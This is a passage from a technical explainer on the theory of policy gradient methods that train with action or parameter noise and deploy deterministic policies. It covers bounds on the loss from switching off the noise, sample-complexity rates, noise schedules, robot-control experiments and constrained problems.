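A deterministic policy with parameters θ computes a single action from each state. Let J₀(θ) be its return without noise and J_σ(θ) its return with noise of standard deviation σ. The noise is a vector of m numbers with mean zero and mean squared length at most mσ². As before, m is the number of action components for action noise (GPOMDP) and the number of policy parameters for parameter noise (PGPE).

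Suppose that J₀ changes by at most ℓ per unit of distance in θ. With parameter noise, J_σ(θ) is the average of J₀ at the perturbed parameters. The average length of the perturbation is at most σ√m, so

|J_σ(θ) − J₀(θ)| ≤ ℓσ√m.

With action noise, the same bound holds if ℓ is the return's sensitivity to the action at each step, summed over all steps.

Now let θ_K be the final parameters. The best noisy return J_σ* is at least J₀* − ℓσ√m, because the best noiseless policy is still available with noise added. Applying the bound again at θ_K gives

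J₀* − J₀(θ_K) ≤ J_σ* − J_σ(θ_K) + 2ℓσ√m.

The paper has a factor of 3 instead of 2, because its proof uses a looser bound on J₀* − J_σ*.

A policy trained with noise can fall short of the best deterministic policy even after the noise is removed, because its mean action was chosen to suit the noise. Consider a one-step task in which the reward is 1 for action 0 and falls by 1 per unit to the left and by 0.5 per unit to the right. Uniform noise with standard deviation σ = 0.3 moves the action by up to 0.52 either way. The best noisy policy has a mean action of 0.17, because the reward falls twice as fast to the left, and it earns 0.83 on average. Without the noise, it always takes action 0.17 and earns 0.91, which is still 0.09 less than the best deterministic policy earns by taking action 0.

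Montenegro and colleagues extend this example to m dimensions and get a loss of at least 0.28ℓσ√m. Their upper bound on the same loss is 2ℓσ√m, so the two bounds differ by a factor of about seven.

The lower bound depends on the sharp corner in the reward. If J₀ is smooth with constant L, the first-order effect of the noise averages to zero, so J_σ and J₀ differ by at most Lmσ²/2. The loss then shrinks with σ² instead of σ. In discounted linear-quadratic control with action noise, there is no loss because the same controller is optimal with and without the noise.

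### Why less noise requires more trajectories

Montenegro and colleagues want the deployed policy to be within ε of the best deterministic one, apart from any slack. They allow an error of ε/2 from training and ε/2 from switching off the noise, which gives a noise level of σ = ε/(6ℓ√m).

The number of trajectories in the last-iterate theorem is proportional to χ⁴LV/ε³, and V grows like m/σ². If σ is proportional to ε, V grows like ε⁻² and the number of trajectories grows like ε⁻⁵. This assumes that the environment and the policy are smooth, so that L does not depend on σ. If the noise alone makes the return smooth, L also grows like m/σ², and the number of trajectories grows like ε⁻⁷.

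| | Action noise (GPOMDP) | Parameter noise (PGPE) |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness from the noise alone | χ⁴m⁴ / ((1−γ)¹³ε⁷) | χ⁴m⁴ / ((1−γ)¹²ε⁷) |
| Smooth environment and policy | χ⁴m² / ((1−γ)¹⁰ε⁵) | χ⁴m² / ((1−γ)⁹ε⁵) |

The powers of the horizon are larger than for fixed noise because ℓ is of order (1−γ)⁻². For example, ℓ is 10,100 for a robot with six motors and γ = 0.99 if rewards are at most 1 and both the reward and the log-probability of each transition change by at most 1 per unit of action. A target gap of 10, a tenth of the maximum return, then requires σ to be about 0.00007, which multiplies the variance bound by about 2 × 10⁸ compared with σ = 1. Montenegro and colleagues present the formula to show that convergence to a deterministic policy is possible, not as a practical way to choose σ.

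The quadratic bound for smooth returns gives a better rate than the paper's. It allows σ² = ε/(2Lm), so V contributes only a factor of ε⁻¹, and the total is of order ε⁻⁴. Like the table, this rate assumes that J_σ satisfies gradient domination with a χ that does not depend on σ.

### Action noise against parameter noise

In the earlier comparison at fixed σ, the PGPE and GPOMDP bounds for the robot with six motors were equal at 600 parameters. When σ is proportional to ε, they are equal at 60. For the linear controller with 102 parameters, the PGPE bound is a sixth of the GPOMDP bound at fixed σ and almost three times the GPOMDP bound when σ is proportional to ε. Switching off the noise loses more performance when m is large, so the parameter noise has to be smaller, and the PGPE bound grows with m² instead of m.

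The size of the sensor readings complicated the comparison for fixed noise, but it cancels here because larger readings increase V under action noise by the same factor as they increase ℓ² under parameter noise.

### From the noiseless return to the noisy one

These bounds assume gradient domination for J_σ. Montenegro and colleagues show that J_σ inherits it from J₀, with extra slack. Suppose

J₀* − J₀(θ) ≤ χ‖∇J₀(θ)‖ + β.

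With parameter noise, the gradient of J_σ at θ is the average of ∇J₀ at the perturbed parameters, so it differs from ∇J₀(θ) by at most Lσ√m. Replacing one gradient by the other adds χLσ√m to the right side. Replacing the gap of J₀ by the gap of J_σ adds at most ℓσ√m, because J_σ* is an average of noiseless returns and cannot exceed J₀*. The result is

J_σ* − J_σ(θ) ≤ χ‖∇J_σ(θ)‖ + β + (χL + ℓ)σ√m.

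The domination constant stays the same, but J_σ generally has slack even if J₀ has none. For action noise, a larger constant of order (1−γ)⁻⁴ replaces L. The proof for action noise also assumes that J_σ* cannot exceed J₀*. This can fail because noise can produce actions that no policy in the class would choose, but allowing for it adds only another ℓσ√m to the slack.

Because the slack now contains χLσ√m, σ must also shrink in proportion to 1/χ. The number of trajectories is then of order χ⁶m²/((1−γ)¹¹ε⁵) for parameter noise and χ⁶m²/((1−γ)¹⁴ε⁵) for action noise.

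The earlier objection to a uniform χ over unrestricted parameters also applies to J₀. However, the derivation uses gradient domination only at θ, so it still works inside a smaller region where the inequality holds.

For action noise, Fisher non-degeneracy also gives a χ proportional to σ√m/λ, where λ measures how strongly the noiseless action responds to the parameters in the states that the noisy policy visits. If λ were fixed, less noise would improve χ, and the resulting rate of ε⁻¹λ⁻⁴ would beat the lower bound of ε⁻². But Montenegro and colleagues explain that λ can depend on σ. For example, if a system starts at rest at s = 0 and the controller is a = θs, only the noise moves the system, so λ is proportional to σ² and the rate becomes ε⁻⁹.

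### Experiments with five noise levels

Montenegro and colleagues trained linear controllers on three simulated robots with noise variances σ² of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. Each run used 2,000 updates with 100 trajectories per update, and each setting was repeated five times. The table lists the variances that gave the best deterministic policies. The second-to-last column divides the PGPE bound by the GPOMDP bound, using the ε⁻⁵ rates above with 1/(1−γ) replaced by the trajectory length.

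| Task | Steps | Parameters | Best σ², PGPE | Best σ², GPOMDP | Ratio of bounds | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 200 | 16 | 10 | 1 | 0.3 | PGPE |
| Hopper | 100 | 33 | 1 | 10 | 1.2 | GPOMDP |
| HalfCheetah | 100 | 102 | 1 | 10 | 2.9 | GPOMDP |

The gap between the noisy and the noiseless return grew with σ, as the theory predicts, and the best noise level was always an intermediate one. The ratio of the bounds is below 1 only where PGPE did better, whereas the bounds for fixed σ would have favoured PGPE on all three tasks. But three tasks are weak evidence, and the ratios ignore constants.

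The noise levels are far from the theoretical ones. A variance of 10 is a standard deviation of about 3.2, while the motors in these simulations accept commands between −1 and 1.

### Reducing the noise in phases

The formula σ = ε/(6ℓ√m) requires tiny noise from the first update, when exploration matters most. Practitioners instead start with a lot of noise and reduce it. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods with Dynamic Stochasticity*, analyze this practice with an algorithm called PES (phased exploration schedule). It runs ordinary policy gradient in phases p = 0, 1, 2, …, each with a fixed noise level

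σ_p = σ_max · (p+1)^(−y),

and starts each phase from the final parameters of the previous one. The exponent y > 0 controls how fast the noise falls, and the last phase has σ = ε.

The two-peaked return g from an earlier section shows why learning with noise might help. Without noise, a run that starts near the lower peak, at x = 1/2, ends there. With Gaussian parameter noise of σ = 0.3, the averaged return has a single peak at x = −0.215, so the run moves left across the valley. Switching off the noise there would leave a gap of 0.70, but if the noise shrinks gradually, the run continues to the higher peak. But noise favours broad peaks over narrow ones, so it can also lead a run to a wide but lower peak.

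The convergence proof must show that a good policy for one noise level is a good start for the next. This requires J_σ to change smoothly with σ, which the conditions on the mean and variance of the noise do not ensure. For example, the return could jump at a σ where the noise changed from a coin flip between −σ and σ to a uniform distribution. Montenegro and colleagues therefore assume that the noise at level σ is σ times a random vector with a fixed distribution, as Gaussian noise is. J_σ(θ) then changes by at most ℓ√m per unit of σ.

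The excess gap at the start of a phase is thus at most ε + C(σ_{p−1} − σ_p), where C = (χL + 3ℓ)√m. The last-iterate theorem gives the cost of reducing it to ε, which is at most proportional to

C(σ_{p−1} − σ_p) / (ε⁴σ_p²).

The sum of (σ_{p−1} − σ_p)/σ_p² over all phases is roughly the integral of 1/σ² from ε to σ_max, which is about 1/ε, so the total is of order Cχ⁴/ε⁵. (The theorem is stated with χ², but its proof gives χ⁴.) Using the Hessian-aided method HARPG in each phase instead improves the rate to ε⁻⁴.

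Fixed noise at σ = ε has the same ε⁻⁵ rate with a logarithm in place of C, and C is usually much larger, so the theorem does not show that phases save trajectories. The proof also assumes gradient domination for J₀, which bounds the gap at any local optimum by the slack. In the two-peaked example the slack is at least 1.34, which is more than the gap at the lower peak, so the theorem does not explain the escape from that peak.

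The guaranteed final gap is (1 + C)ε + β rather than ε + β. For the robot with six motors, C is above 74,000, so guaranteeing a gap of 10 + β requires ε below 0.00014. This is mostly because the same ε sets both the accuracy of each phase and the final noise. Choosing the final noise separately would reduce the total dependence on C from the sixth power to the square.

### Learning the noise level

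Deep reinforcement learning programs usually train σ along with the other parameters. The same paper calls this SL-PG (stochasticity-learning policy gradient). The algorithm sets σ = f(ξ), with f between σ_min > 0 and σ_max, and follows the gradient in θ and ξ together. The lower limit is necessary because V grows like 1/σ². After on the order of ε⁻³σ_min⁻² trajectories, the gap between the last policy and the best noisy policy is at most ε plus the slack.

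This guarantee does not cover the policy without the noise, because the learned σ may end up large. In one example from the paper, the reward is max(0, a) and the policy always aims at 0. With uniform noise the average reward is 0.43σ, so the gradient raises σ, and switching off the noise reduces the reward to zero. Recovering a guarantee for deterministic policies requires assuming that every nearly optimal noisy policy has noise of order ε. Setting σ_min = ε then gives ε⁻⁵, as for PES.

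SL-PG also needs gradient domination in θ and ξ jointly, and the bounds on σ make this hard to satisfy. Since f is bounded, its slope goes to zero as σ approaches σ_max. A policy with σ near σ_max and the best θ for that noise level therefore has almost no gradient, even if less noise would be better. In the one-step task with the sharp corner, with σ between 0.01 and 0.5, the slack must be at least 0.28 for this reason alone.

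Montenegro and colleagues compared the methods on Swimmer, with 5,000 updates per run. Both versions of PES started at σ = 1. One had 25 phases and ended at σ = 0.04, and the other changed σ at every update and ended at 0.014. SL-PG used σ = exp(ξ), which has no positive lower bound and so falls outside the theorem. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs of the return after the noise was switched off, and how much switching it off changed the return.

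| Method | Parameter noise | Change | Action noise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PES, 25 phases | 61.1 ± 1.1 | −0.12 | 28.9 ± 9.9 | +0.44 |
| PES, 5,000 phases | 60.4 ± 2.3 | −0.27 | 29.2 ± 8.7 | +0.33 |
| SL-PG | 61.4 ± 2.7 | −0.21 | 49.8 ± 13.4 | −1.19 |

With parameter noise, the three methods were indistinguishable. With action noise, SL-PG lost the most when the noise was switched off but still finished about 20 points ahead. Montenegro and colleagues attribute the difference to local optima, which SL-PG can escape by adjusting σ, while PES gets stuck if its phases are too short. On this task, the quality of training mattered far more than the loss from switching off the noise, and PES is better only at controlling that loss.

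### Deterministic policies under constraints

Switching off the noise also changes the expected costs in a constrained problem. Each expected cost is a return for a different reward function, so it can change by up to ℓσ√m, where ℓ is now the sensitivity of that cost. A policy that exactly meets a limit with noise may therefore exceed it without noise. Tightening each limit by this amount before training prevents this.

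In *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis of C-PG to this setting. They show that if C-PG trains with action or parameter noise and the user then switches the noise off, the last policy converges to the best deterministic policy that satisfies the constraints.

The main alternative, D-PGPD (Rozada et al., 2025), trains a deterministic policy from the start and relies on randomness in the environment for exploration, which may not be enough in a nearly deterministic system. Unlike C-PG, it handles only one constraint. Its sample-based version needs on the order of ε⁻¹⁸ trajectories, which is 10¹⁸ at ε = 0.1, ignoring constants.

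Under constraints, the best deterministic policy can earn much less reward than the best stochastic policy, as on the constrained slot machine, and neither guarantee changes this.
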